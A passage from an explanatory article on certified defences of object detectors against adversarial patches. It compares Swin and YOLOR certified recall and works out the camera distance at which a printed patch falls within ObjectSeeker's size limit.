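| Swin, COCO | 69.6 | 68.9 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |
| YOLOR, COCO | 70.3 | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

The Swin detector did better on PASCAL VOC and worse on COCO. In image classification, by contrast, earlier studies found that vision transformers have better certified robustness than convolutional networks, according to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*.

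For COCO, Xiang and colleagues measured certified recall at a setting where the detector finds 60% of objects in clean images. The Swin detector's 11.7% is therefore about a fifth of the objects it normally finds. The other objects aren't necessarily easy to hide, but ObjectSeeker can't guarantee that the detector will still find them.

The guarantee also applies to printed patches, provided there is only one and it stays within the size limit in the camera's image. In a 640 by 480 pixel image, a 1% limit allows a square patch about 55 pixels wide. With a 60-degree field of view, the 40 cm patch that Thys and colleagues used reaches that size at about 4 metres, and these certificates no longer apply any closer than that.
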